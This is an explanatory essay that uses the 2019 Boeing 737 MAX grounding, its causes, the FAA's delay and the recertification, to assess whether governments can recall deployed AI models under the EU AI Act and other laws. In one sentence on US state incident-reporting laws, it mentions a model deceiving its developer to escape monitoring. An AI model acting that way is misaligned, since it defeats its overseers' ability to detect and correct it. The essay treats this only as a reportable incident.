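# The 2019 Boeing 737 MAX grounding as a model for recalling deployed AI

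## How was the 737 MAX grounded, and why did the US regulator act after others?

In March 2019 aviation authorities around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner then two years into service, after two crashes that killed 346 people. Eight days after the second crash, no airline was flying it. Writers on AI governance cite the grounding as an example of a public power they say their own field lacks, the power to withdraw a dangerous automated system that customers already have. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, surveyed forty AI governance instruments from five jurisdictions and found binding requirements on stopping a system in only seven. The claim that AI governance lacks this power is too broad if it means that the power exists nowhere, since EU law contains recall powers and a US export-control order in June 2026 led the developer Anthropic to withdraw two models.

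A grounding is an official order that bars an aircraft type from flying, either altogether or in one country's airspace. The closest AI equivalent is a recall, which withdraws a system that people are already using. The effect of a recall depends heavily on where the model runs. A provider can switch off a hosted model because it runs on computers the provider controls. The developer of an open-weight model has published its trained parameters, so anyone can keep and run a copy.

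### The aircraft and the fault

A regulator must approve an airliner's design before it can enter service. For Boeing's aircraft, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives this approval, called a type certificate. The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967 and amended that certificate on 8 March 2017 to cover the first MAX, the twelfth derivative of the original, so the MAX did not need a wholly new one. These details come from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the main public account of the affair, which Democratic staff wrote for the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The report is severe, and its wording is best read with its authorship in mind, but it quotes the underlying records at length.

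The MAX had larger and heavier engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it behaved close to a stall, the point at which a wing meets the air too steeply to keep its lift. According to Business Jet Traveler, Boeing's engineers added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, to deal with that difference. When the angle between the wing and the oncoming air passed a threshold, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down without any command from the pilots.

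MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor, a vane on the outside of the aircraft. If the vane wrongly showed a steep angle, MCAS pushed the nose down in level flight, for up to ten seconds at a time. Pilots could stop and reverse the movement with switches on the control column, but because the false reading remained, MCAS could start again five seconds after they released the switches. The cycle ended only if the crew cut power to the stabilizer's motor with a separate pair of switches. The same false reading could also set off several warnings, including a violently shaking control column. Most crews had never heard of MCAS, because in March 2016 the FAA had agreed to Boeing's request to leave it out of the flight manual.

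Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta on 29 October 2018 and crashed into the Java Sea thirteen minutes later, killing all 189 people on board. The pilots had tried to counter more than twenty MCAS activations. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. Investigators later traced both crashes to a false sensor reading followed by repeated nose-down commands, but the Indonesian report listed nine contributing factors, including maintenance and crew actions, and did not rank them.

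### The 132 days between the crashes

On 7 November 2018, nine days after the first crash, the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive, a binding order to correct an unsafe condition in an aircraft type. The FAA warned that one erroneous sensor could produce repeated nose-down commands and possible "impact with terrain". The directive required crews to respond with an existing procedure for a runaway stabilizer but required no changes to the aircraft.

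The directive also did not mention MCAS. FAA staff had put the name in a draft and then removed it. Stephen Dickson, who became head of the agency in 2019, told Congress that using a name missing from the pilots' documents might have confused them in an emergency. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, disagreed in evidence reproduced by the House committee. Endsley argued that the directive left pilots without an understanding of how the system worked, that the symptoms differed from those of an ordinary runaway stabilizer, and that the FAA should have required training. Three days after the directive, Boeing described MCAS by name to airlines, under pressure from them.

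So the crew was the safeguard until the software was fixed. Boeing officials said this to the American Airlines pilots' union on 27 November, and Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, later defended the same design philosophy to congressional staff. A Boeing official at the union meeting guessed that a software fix would take about six weeks, but in December the FAA estimated that it would take until July 2019.

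That December estimate accompanied a formal risk analysis of MCAS, which the FAA's Seattle office prepared on 3 December and a review board considered on 11 December. The office used the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM), an FAA procedure for predicting how many accidents a known defect will cause if nobody repairs it. Even with the November directive in force, the analysts predicted a little over 15 fatal crashes and more than 2,900 deaths across a fleet of 4,800 aircraft over thirty years.

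The House committee read this as one fatal crash every two years, and the division is right:

15 crashes ÷ 30 years = 0.5 crashes a year

But 4,800 was the size the fleet was expected to reach. In March 2019 there were 387 aircraft, about a twelfth as many. If all 4,800 flew for the full thirty years, they would accumulate 144,000 aircraft-years, which gives a rate per aircraft:

144,000 aircraft-years ÷ 15 crashes = 9,600 aircraft-years per crash

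At that rate, 387 aircraft would have about 0.04 crashes a year, or one every 25 years. The chance of a crash in the seven months or so until the expected repair would be roughly 2%. The headline figure of one crash every two years would put it at about 25%. Both estimates come from the same analysis, but they would probably lead to different decisions.

The lower number is the better reading of what the analysts had found, and may help explain why the result did not alarm the people who saw it. But it depended on the analysts' assumption that one pilot in a hundred would fail to respond correctly when MCAS misfired. If one in ten failed instead, and crashes rose in proportion, the 2% would become about 20%. There was evidence for a worse figure than one in a hundred. In a simulator in 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to react to the fault, where FAA guidance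 allowed four, and judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing has found no record of having told the FAA about this result.

The MAX's own history supports the same conclusion. About 240 were in service when the Lion Air aircraft crashed, seventeen months after the type's first commercial flight. If deliveries had risen steadily, the fleet had by then flown roughly 170 aircraft-years with one crash, compared with a predicted rate of one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years. A single accident is poor evidence for a rate, and the prediction assumed that the directive had warned crews, whereas the Lion Air crew had no such warning. Still, the observed rate was more than fifty times the predicted one, and the whole case for continued flight was that a written warning would reduce the risk by that much.

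The FAA also had no agreed way to get from TARAM's number to a decision. In a report on the National Academies' 2022 review of the method, The Columbian described TARAM's output as very precise figures that rest on subjective judgments. The Transportation Department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, found in 2023 that the FAA lacked measured data on how pilots react to abnormal situations. The inspector general's first recommendation, HSToday reported, was that the agency write down how it decides whether to ground a fleet.

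The MAX therefore kept flying, and Boeing delivered nearly 150 more between the two crashes. On 14 February 2019, FAA officials briefed two senior members of Congress and called the Lion Air accident a "one-off". The second crash came twenty-four days later. In April, Ethiopian investigators reported that the crew had attempted the recommended procedure.

### From 10 to 18 March 2019

Ethiopian Airlines stopped flying its other MAX aircraft on the day of the crash, a Sunday, and needed nobody's permission to do so. Loyola University Chicago's *Grounding* describes this as the simple case, in which an airline polices itself.

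China's civil aviation authority issued the first state grounding order on Monday 11 March. The same day, the FAA sent other regulators its *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2019). In it, the agency acknowledged that outside reports were comparing the two crashes, but said it had no data yet on which to draw conclusions or act. It listed what it had done since the Lion Air crash and said it expected to make changes to MCAS mandatory by April. In effect, the FAA was telling foreign authorities both that the aircraft could fly and that a repair to its flight controls was a few weeks away.

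Few other regulators waited for the FAA. By the end of Tuesday 12 March, the EU, Australia, Singapore, Malaysia and Oman, among others, had closed their airspace to the 737 MAX. At 6:10 that evening, the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, announced that the agency's review had found "no systemic performance issues" and no basis for a grounding. He added that no other authority had given the FAA data that would justify one. This was broadly accurate, as the other regulators had acted without such data.

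Bahrami later told the House committee's staff what changed on Wednesday 13 March. Boeing asked for an urgent call that morning. The participants overlaid the tracks of the Ethiopian and Lion Air flights, and Boeing's staff explained the similarities. Nobody had yet read the Ethiopian flight recorder. Boeing also reported that a wing flap actuator found in the wreckage was in the retracted position, which mattered because MCAS operates only when the flaps are up. Bahrami went to Elwell's office and said that they needed to ground the fleet.

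Canada's transport minister, Marc Garneau, also announced an immediate ban that Wednesday, as Fighter Sweep reported. That afternoon President Trump announced a US ban, which Reints (2019) described in *Trump Grounds All U.S. Boeing 737 Max Planes* as a reversal of the FAA's initial support for the aircraft. The FAA issued its order at 3 p.m., after 51 other regulators had already acted. Boeing said it had recommended the suspension itself out of caution and still had full confidence in the aircraft. By 18 March all 387 aircraft were grounded.

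### The legal basis

Aviation authorities grounded the MAX through separate orders, and no international body directed them to do so. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, the treaty that governs civil aviation, every state has complete and exclusive sovereignty over the airspace above its territory. The FAA had certified the design of the MAX, but that certification gave the aircraft no right to enter Chinese or European airspace if the authorities there objected. China could therefore act on its own judgment the day after the crash, while the FAA was still defending the aircraft.

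The American order had the same territorial limits. The FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019) prohibited US-certificated operators from flying the MAX anywhere and prohibited anyone from flying it in US territory. Only 74 of the 387 aircraft were on the US register. The order did not cover a Turkish airline flying within Turkey, and the worldwide grounding consisted of several dozen national ones.

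The FAA cited two provisions of federal transport law. The first, 49 U.S.C. 40113(a), gives the agency general power to take the actions needed to carry out its safety duties, including issuing orders. The second, 49 U.S.C. 46105(c), lets it issue an order that takes effect at once if the head of the FAA determines that an air safety emergency requires immediate action. Such an order needs no prior approval from a court or consent from the manufacturer.

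The FAA had to cite little evidence in the order, which is perhaps its most striking feature. The stated ground was that wreckage and satellite tracking showed "some similarities" between the accidents, enough to justify investigating whether they had a common cause. Elwell did not find that MCAS was defective, and the order does not mention MCAS.

The order allowed aircraft already in the air to finish their flights but not take off again. The FAA could permit flights without passengers to reach storage or repair, and could license test flights of a changed design, so the work needed to lift the order could continue. An airline that disobeyed risked losing its operating certificate. Anyone with a substantial interest had sixty days to ask a federal appeals court to review the order. The order had no expiry date and would remain in force until the FAA decided that the emergency was over.

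### Why the FAA waited

The law does not explain the delay, because the agency had the same power to ground the aircraft on Monday as on Wednesday. It had also used that power before over less serious harm. According to Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019), the last new type it had grounded was the Boeing 787 in 2013, after battery fires that killed nobody.

The FAA says it waited because it wanted data linking the two crashes. The inspector general's 2023 report largely supports this explanation, based on emails sent between 10 and 13 March, according to passages quoted in AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max*. The agency received preliminary flight data on 11 March, but the data were too coarse to compare with the detailed record from Lion Air. Officials were also receiving information about the Ethiopian aircraft's configuration that suggested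 MCAS might not be involved. If that information concerned the flaps, as it may well have, the retracted actuator would have removed the main reason for doubt.

The same report found that individual engineers in the FAA's Seattle office had recommended grounding the aircraft during the investigation because the accidents looked alike to them. Officials in Seattle and at headquarters chose to wait. Wallace called this an override in *FAA headquarters initially overrode its own engineers' 737 Max grounding recommendation*. The word is reasonable for the outcome, but it suggests a more formal proposal than the quoted passages describe.

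One of the engineers had drafted an analysis that estimated the risk at more than 13 times what FAA guidelines allow, and an FAA official said that it implied a 25% chance of an accident within 60 days, the NZ Herald reported. The December analysis, scaled to the 387 aircraft then flying, implies a chance of less than 1% over the same period. The engineer never finished the draft and managers never reviewed it. The inspector general was again told that the reason was the lack of detailed flight data.

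The regulators disagreed about which side had to produce the evidence. The FAA treated the MAX as safe until data showed otherwise, while the regulators that moved first considered a second unexplained loss of a new aircraft type, minutes after take-off, reason enough to ground it until someone could show that it was safe. The FAA's rule has some merit in general, since two crashes can easily have different causes and a regulator that grounds on resemblance alone will sometimes be wrong. It is harder to defend in this case because the agency already knew that every MAX had a flaw that could bring it down, and that no aircraft had yet received the repair. A similar crash should therefore have counted for much more than it would have for an aircraft with a clean record. The inspector general did not go so far, and concluded that the decision to wait "aligned with [the FAA's] typical processes",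 while calling those processes outdated.

No MAX crashed between 10 and 13 March. At the rate in the engineer's draft, three more days of flying carried a risk of between 1% and 2%. The same rate over the 132 days after the Lion Air crash gives nearly even odds of a second crash. This comparison relies on hindsight, because the draft was written after the second crash and the fleet had been smaller in the autumn. Even so, most of the danger lay in the months between the two crashes, when the FAA knew about the fault, pilots had been warned in writing and the repair date kept moving. No other regulator grounded the aircraft in those months either.

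## What had to be proved before the 737 MAX could fly again?

When the FAA defended the MAX on 11 March 2019, it expected to order a change to MCAS by April. The repair took until November 2020 because reviewers kept finding more to correct in the aircraft and in the way the FAA had approved it. Boeing eventually had to show that a crew could keep flying and land safely after any single failure, regardless of how fast the pilots reacted.

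### How the original approval went wrong

Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. In March 2016 it approved a redesign that gave the software more authority at low speed, where the stabilizer has less effect and must move further. After the crashes, the FAA convened the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, to examine the FAA's original approval of the flight control system. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) describes the redesign as a change from a "relatively benign" system to a "much more aggressive" one.

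Boeing repeated its hazard assessment after the redesign and again rated an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", two grades below "catastrophic". The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, later reviewed the basis for that rating in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*. Boeing had moved the stabilizer in a simulator as MCAS would and watched how pilots coped. It did not simulate the sensor failure that would cause the movement, so the pilots faced no shaking control column and no warnings that their airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Boeing also assumed, in line with FAA guidance, that pilots would act at once to relieve the force on the controls. The crews on both accident flights, and on the Lion Air flight that immediately preceded the first crash and landed safely, responded differently from one another and from what Boeing had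 assumed.

Boeing submitted no certification documents about MCAS's increased authority, and key FAA certification engineers did not know about it, although the agency's flight-test staff did (AIN, *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA*, 2021). The FAA had not concentrated on MCAS because Boeing had not identified it as significant (Gates, *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight*, 2021). The Transportation Department's inspector general concluded that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash (DOT OIG, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes*).

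The omission of MCAS from the pilots' manual made this worse. Boeing asked for the omission within hours of approving the redesign, and the FAA officials who agreed did not know that MCAS had changed. JATR found that, as a result, the FAA board responsible for pilot training could not properly judge what training the aircraft needed. Boeing had a commercial interest in the decision because it had promised Southwest Airlines a rebate of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training.

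Boeing employees also did much of the certification work. US law allows the FAA to delegate such work to qualified people at a manufacturer, and most aviation authorities do something similar. JATR criticized the FAA office overseeing Boeing for having too few experienced engineers to assess the work independently, though it did not object to delegation itself. It also noted reports of undue pressure on the Boeing staff who acted for the FAA, and the inspector general found that the arrangement did not ensure those employees' independence.

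JATR and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure both concluded that an aircraft could comply with the rules and still be unsafe. Because the MAX was a derivative, the FAA had to assess only the changed parts and the areas they affected. JATR found that this approach was adequate for assessing separate changes but not their combined effects, and that Boeing never evaluated MCAS as a whole in the documents it submitted.

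### The faults and their remedies

The FAA (2020) published a summary of its review on the day it lifted the grounding, listing seven safety issues and the correction for each. The most obvious issue was that MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor. The new software compares the sensors on the two sides of the aircraft and switches MCAS off for the rest of the flight if their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time. The readings differed by about 20 degrees on the Lion Air flight and 59 degrees on the Ethiopian Airlines flight, so the new software would have disabled MCAS on both.

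Boeing also stopped the system from activating repeatedly. The new version no longer resets when pilots release the switches on the control column. It can activate only once each time the measured angle rises above the threshold, and it resets only after the angle falls well below it.

A single command can still move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees, which takes about nine seconds at 0.27 degrees a second. The danger in the accidents came from successive commands, each of which moved the stabilizer further regardless of its position. The new software stops moving the stabilizer while the pilots can still control the aircraft's pitch with the control column alone. This limit matters if the sensor comparison misses an error.

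Many commenters on the proposed repair thought two sensors were too few, and some, including the families of the Ethiopian Airlines victims and the British pilots' union, asked for at least three. With two sensors, a computer can detect that one is wrong but not which one, whereas with three it can discard the odd reading and keep working. The FAA replied in *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) that MCAS did not need to keep working, because the aircraft could fly and land safely without it.

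The FAA held that Boeing could not simply remove MCAS, because without it the control column feels lighter near a stall than the regulations permit. But the FAA applies that rule to an aircraft with everything working. After a failure, it requires only that the aircraft can continue safely and land. The agency compared this with a twin-engined aircraft, which needs two working engines to meet all the rules but must also be able to land on one.

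That is a reasonable answer for MCAS, but it does not cover the false warnings that a failed sensor can still set off, which Canada and Europe addressed separately.

The crews' difficulties were a separate issue. Boeing wrote or revised eight emergency procedures. More importantly, the FAA would no longer accept that safe flight after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system could depend on how promptly the crew carried out a procedure. In November 2018, it had relied on crews to act promptly.

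The FAA also made Boeing submit a single analysis of the whole trim system, HSToday reported, which exposed a fault that did not originate in MCAS. In very rare cases, a failure inside a flight control computer, such as a defect in one integrated circuit, could move the stabilizer wrongly, and the pilots would have to respond in time. Boeing added a monitor that lets the two computers check each other and shut down a false command. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) records that independent experts used simulator tests to evaluate new monitors for processor and memory failures before closing the item.

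Boeing also found that some of the stabilizer's wiring violated the FAA's separation rules, and had to move or replace it. On many MAX aircraft, the warning for disagreement between the two angle-of-attack sensors had never worked, because Boeing had mistakenly tied it to an optional display. New display software made the warning standard. The last item on the FAA's list was maintenance. A repair shop had miscalibrated the replacement sensor on the Lion Air aircraft and nobody had noticed, so the sensor's manufacturer added an independent final check to its repair manual.

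### Training and checks on each aircraft

Before the grounding, pilots of the previous 737 model could move to the MAX after a one-hour lesson on a tablet. In May 2019 Boeing proposed that they should still not need simulator training, but in January 2020 it recommended simulator training. The world then had only 34 full-motion MAX simulators.

The FAA tested the new procedures and training in September 2020, together with the Brazilian, Canadian and European authorities and airline pilots of varied experience. They concluded that airline pilots needed special training on the ground and in a full flight simulator. Under the FAA's rules, US airline pilots had to complete this training before they flew the MAX again.

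For each grounded aircraft, the operator also had to install the new flight-control and display software, change the wiring, and test both angle-of-attack sensors with a device that holds each vane at a known angle. The aircraft then had to make an operational readiness flight before it carried passengers.

New aircraft needed the same changes before delivery. Each aircraft also needs its own airworthiness certificate, in addition to the type certificate for the design. Boeing staff had previously issued airworthiness certificates on the FAA's behalf. The FAA took back that authority for the MAX, so its own staff had to approve each new aircraft.

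### Who did the checking

The FAA also took back the job of deciding whether the redesigned MCAS complied with the rules, and delegated none of those decisions. More than 40 of its staff worked on the review full-time, and the agency counted over 60,000 hours of work. But most of the test evidence still came from Boeing. The FAA analyzed more than 4,000 hours of the company's testing, while only about 50 of the agency's own hours were flight or simulator tests.

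The same limit applied to the foreign regulators, who reviewed identical data from Boeing. Their separate reviews could catch a mistake in the FAA's reasoning more easily than a gap in the data. Another check came from the FAA's Technical Advisory Board, whose members were from the US Air Force, NASA, a government transport research center and parts of the FAA that had not worked on the original approval. Boeing and the FAA had to resolve every finding that the board considered necessary for the return to service.

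The FAA told JATR that it was not creating the panel to inform the decision on whether to let the plane return to service, although the FAA says it did consider the panel's findings. JATR's report is therefore evidence about the original approval, not an endorsement of the repair.

The accident investigators could not clear the aircraft to fly, but their findings informed the review. The NTSB generally supported the proposed MCAS changes, and the FAA worked through the recommendations in Indonesia's final report on the Lion Air crash. Ethiopia's final report on the second crash did not appear until December 2022, two years after the MAX had returned to service, so the FAA had to rely on preliminary and interim findings.

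Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee also concluded that Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. If they were right, Boeing still had some influence over decisions the FAA had taken back from it. The effect on the repaired aircraft was probably limited, since the new design was not supposed to depend on pilots reacting quickly, but the episode weakens the FAA's claim that its review was independent.

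Transport Canada and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency cleared the MAX in January 2021 with conditions of their own. Both allowed pilots to stop the control column from shaking when a faulty sensor had triggered it, so that the shaking would not distract them. The European agency also temporarily barred pilots from using the autopilot on certain high-precision approaches.

### How the grounding ended

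The FAA did not set a return date in advance. It published its proposed repair on 6 August 2020, almost seventeen months after the emergency order, and received about 230 public comments. The final version differed only slightly, with corrections to two of the crew checklists.

The FAA rescinded the grounding order on 18 November 2020, 616 days after issuing it. For aircraft already on the US register, the rescission took effect only on 20 November, when the FAA published Airworthiness Directive 2020-24-02. The directive prohibited further flight until an operator had made the required corrections. In effect, the FAA replaced a ban on the whole fleet with a condition that each aircraft had to meet, leaving no interval in which those aircraft could legally fly uncorrected.

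The old order immediately stopped applying to foreign-registered aircraft entering US airspace, but the FAA said it would restrict access for any aircraft whose home authority did not require the new design or something at least as safe. The FAA could not order foreign authorities to reopen their own airspace.

Regulators took eight days to ground the world's fleet but far longer to agree that it could fly again. US passenger flights resumed in December 2020, and Canada and Europe followed within weeks. China, the first state to ground the MAX, kept it grounded until 13 January 2023, more than two years after the American order ended.

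### The cost, and two later cases

Estimates put Boeing's direct costs at about $20 billion, which includes fines, compensation and legal fees. A further $60 billion or more in indirect losses comes from about 1,200 cancelled orders:

$60 billion ÷ 1,200 orders = $50 million per order

That looks closer to the sale price of an aircraft than to the profit on one, so adding the two figures would probably overstate Boeing's losses. The criminal penalty was small by comparison. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay just over $2.5 billion to settle a US charge that it had defrauded the FAA, but only $243.6 million of this was a fine. Airlines received $1.77 billion and the victims' families $500 million.

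A grounding can be much shorter than this. On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight, and the FAA grounded 171 aircraft with similar panels the next day. The FAA approved an inspection and maintenance process, and each aircraft could fly again once it passed. Boeing did not have to redesign a flight-control system, as it had after the 2019 grounding. The 2024 grounding lasted about 20 days, although the FAA also refused to let Boeing expand MAX production.

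In the autumn of 2026, a software fault delayed certification of another version, the MAX 10, which had not yet entered service. The fault was not a safety hazard and did not require a grounding.

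## Can any government order a deployed AI model withdrawn?

Several governments can order a deployed AI model withdrawn, although only EU law has a recall power written specifically for general-purpose models. The claim that AI regulators lack the FAA's power is more accurate if it refers to where their powers come from or what happens after a withdrawal. The existing powers are mostly new or borrowed from other fields of law, and almost no law sets out how a withdrawn model can return to use.

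### Who argues from aviation

Perez uses the whole MAX case, from the emergency order to the directive that let repaired aircraft fly again. He calls the order a "pure example of an emergency halt" because the FAA took an entire class of automated systems out of service before anyone had established a cause. Investigation, repair, validation and a conditional return followed, and Perez argues that AI governance has no equivalent sequence.

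In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that governments model AI regulation on agencies like the FAA, with the release of unsafe models "blocked or reversed", though he did not mention the 737 MAX. Under his proposal, a qualified third party would test every model above a certain level of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or deter deployment if it judged the risks unacceptable, subject to safeguards against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions.

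Amodei's general statement uses the word "reversed", but his list of specific measures mentions only blocking or deterring deployment. Most of what he describes is therefore closer to approving a new aircraft design than to grounding an existing one.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that these ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington, and predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that would lock in its own dominance. That suspicion is fair for any company that proposes rules for its own industry, but it doesn't affect whether governments already have the power to order a model withdrawn.

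### What the survey of forty instruments counted

Perez looked for instruments whose main purpose is to govern AI, including laws, technical standards and developers' own safety frameworks. He counted a stopping requirement as binding if it let a public authority order a halt, obliged a company to carry one out, or required the system to be built so that it could be halted. Seven of the forty instruments qualified. Perez says the survey does not cover every jurisdiction and probably misses some instruments even within its scope.

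The figure makes the law look thinner than it is. Twelve of the forty are voluntary commitments, standards or statements of principle with little or no legal force of their own. Another thirteen are US state laws on companion chatbots, which all address the same problem and could reasonably count as one:

40 instruments − 12 largely voluntary documents − 12 repeated chatbot laws = 16

Seven out of 16 is a much higher proportion, though still a minority.

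The survey also leaves out laws, such as vehicle codes, that govern older activities in which people now use AI. Regulators have used those laws to stop automated systems. Perez himself describes how California suspended Cruise's driverless-taxi permits in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. That same year, Tesla carried out a federal recall of about two million cars through a software update, and every car stayed on the road.

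Privacy law has served the same purpose. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. It restored the service about four weeks later, after making changes the authority had requested.

Six of the seven binding instruments let a public authority order some kind of halt. The seventh, California's AI Transparency Act, requires a developer to revoke a customer's license within 96 hours if the customer has removed the system's ability to label its output as AI-generated, but the system keeps running for everyone else.

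| Law | Who can give the order | On what ground | What the order can require |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 79 | National authorities or the EU's AI Office | A system presents a risk and breaks the Act | Correction, withdrawal or recall of the system |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | "Where necessary and appropriate" | Restriction, withdrawal or recall of a general-purpose model |
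| South Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to life or body | Emergency shutdown |
| South Korea, Framework Act on AI | Minister of Science and ICT | Breach of safety duties, after an investigation | An end to the breach |
| Vietnam, Law on AI | State management agencies | Serious incident | Temporary suspension, recall or reassessment |
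| China, generative AI measures (2023) | Relevant regulators | Refusal to correct a fault, or serious circumstances | Suspension of the service |
| China, human-like AI measures (2026) | Relevant regulators | Refusal to correct a fault | An end to the service |

Korea's emergency power is the most broadly worded, but the minister can only recommend that developers build a shutdown function, so an agency could order a company to use a mechanism it had no duty to install. Perez thinks Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, assigns responsibility for stopping a system more completely than any other national law. China's rules mainly control information, and under the 2023 measures regulators normally order a suspension only after warnings and an order to correct.

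Article 93 is the only binding provision in the survey that covers a general-purpose model itself. The others cover systems or services, such as a chatbot built on a model.

### National recall powers in the EU

The EU's AI Act distinguishes between recalling an AI system and withdrawing it. *Article 3*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines a recall as any measure that aims to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use after deployers (the organizations that use it) have received it. A withdrawal aims to keep a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. A provider that switched off a hosted model could therefore be carrying out a recall, although both definitions refer to AI systems and the Act doesn't define either term separately for models.

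The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 79* sets out the national procedure. A market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules, must evaluate whether a system complies with the Act if it has sufficient reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. If the system does not comply, the authority must require the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the company fails to act adequately, the authority must provisionally restrict, withdraw or recall the system itself. Other member states and the Commission then have three months to object, or 30 days if the system breaks one of the Act's prohibitions.

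Regulators grounded the MAX before finding a breach, but an authority using Article 79 of the EU AI Act must find one before it can order a halt. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR) concluded that an aircraft could comply with the rules and still be unsafe, so the MAX would have been difficult to stop under that requirement.

Article 82 of the Act partly fills this gap. If a "high-risk" system complies with the Act but still presents a risk, the authority must require the company to take appropriate measures to remove that risk. The high-risk category covers uses such as hiring, education and medical devices.

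The larger problem is that the procedure starts before most of the rules that a high-risk system could break. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79* gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the procedure applies. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed those rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The rules that define a high-risk system start on the same dates, so Article 82 has no systems to apply to before then either.

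For now, national authorities can use the recall procedure mainly against systems that break the Act's prohibitions or transparency rules. A recital reproduced by Springlex (2024) confirms that the procedure covers both. One of the prohibitions, which took effect on 2 December 2026, bans AI tools that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent.

Even after 2027, the high-risk rules will generally exempt systems that were already on the market when the rules began to apply, unless their designs change significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. A grounding is useful because it applies to aircraft already in service, so this exemption leaves out many of the AI systems that an equivalent power would need to cover.

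### The Commission and its AI Office

The July amendments also gave the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, sole responsibility for most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. This usually includes a chatbot run by the company that trained its model. The office is also responsible for AI in the largest online platforms and search engines.

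The Office has the powers of a national market surveillance authority, including the power to order recalls. Before it formally finds a company non-compliant, it must show the company its preliminary findings and the measures it is considering. It must also notify the national authority concerned before it orders a withdrawal or recall. If a company does not take the required corrective action, the Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover, which the company can challenge in the EU's Court of Justice.

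A national authority that suspects a breach by one of these systems has to ask the AI Office to investigate, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will. An EU member state therefore cannot do what China did with the MAX and halt such a system on its own judgment. A single supervisor should make decisions more consistent, but it rules out the independent national decisions that grounded the MAX fastest in March 2019.

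According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, the Commission "may request" that a provider restrict the supply of the general-purpose model underlying a system, withdraw it or recall it. This power is stronger than "request" suggests, because a provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Perez.

The Commission has unusually broad grounds for requesting withdrawal or recall, since the request need only be necessary and appropriate. To request measures that reduce a risk, it also needs an evaluation that has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level. The Commission may hold a structured dialogue with the provider first, but does not have to.

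The Commission's recall power is the closest thing in AI law to the FAA's power to ground an aircraft. It is weaker because the provider must carry out the recall, and the penalty for refusing is a fine rather than the loss of an operating certificate.

Articles 79 and 93 are in the same chapter of the Act, which the July amendments did not postpone, so both have applied since August 2026. Perez mentions no use of either power in his account of October 2026, so they are best regarded as untested.

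Many large developers have also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. Signatories agree to restrict, withdraw or recall a model if its systemic risks are unacceptable, but each company decides for itself whether they are.

### Why the US has no dedicated power

A US agency has only the powers Congress gives it, and Congress has not given any agency the power to stop an AI system because it is unsafe. AI has no equivalent of the emergency provision the FAA used to ground the MAX, and developers need no federal certificate that an agency could suspend.

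President Trump's executive order of June 2026 did not create a power to order a deployed model withdrawn. It directed officials to design a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to advanced models, and stated that nothing in the section on that framework authorized mandatory licensing or approval before release. A White House accord that leading developers signed in September recommends controls and audits but does not mention halting a system.

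California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to report critical safety incidents, but neither law gives the officials who receive the reports any power to stop the model. Reportable incidents include some in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. If an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

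The Commerce Department therefore used export controls against two Anthropic models in June 2026. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* calls the resulting withdrawal a recall. The term fits the result, but an export-control order restricts who may have access to a technology and is not legally based on a finding that a product is too dangerous for anyone to use.

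### What US lawmakers have proposed

The American proposal closest to a grounding power is the AI Kill Switch Act, which two House members introduced on 23 July 2026. It would require developers above certain computing-power and revenue thresholds to keep the ability to stop a model from producing output, cut off access to it, suspend a particular pattern of use, or shut it down.

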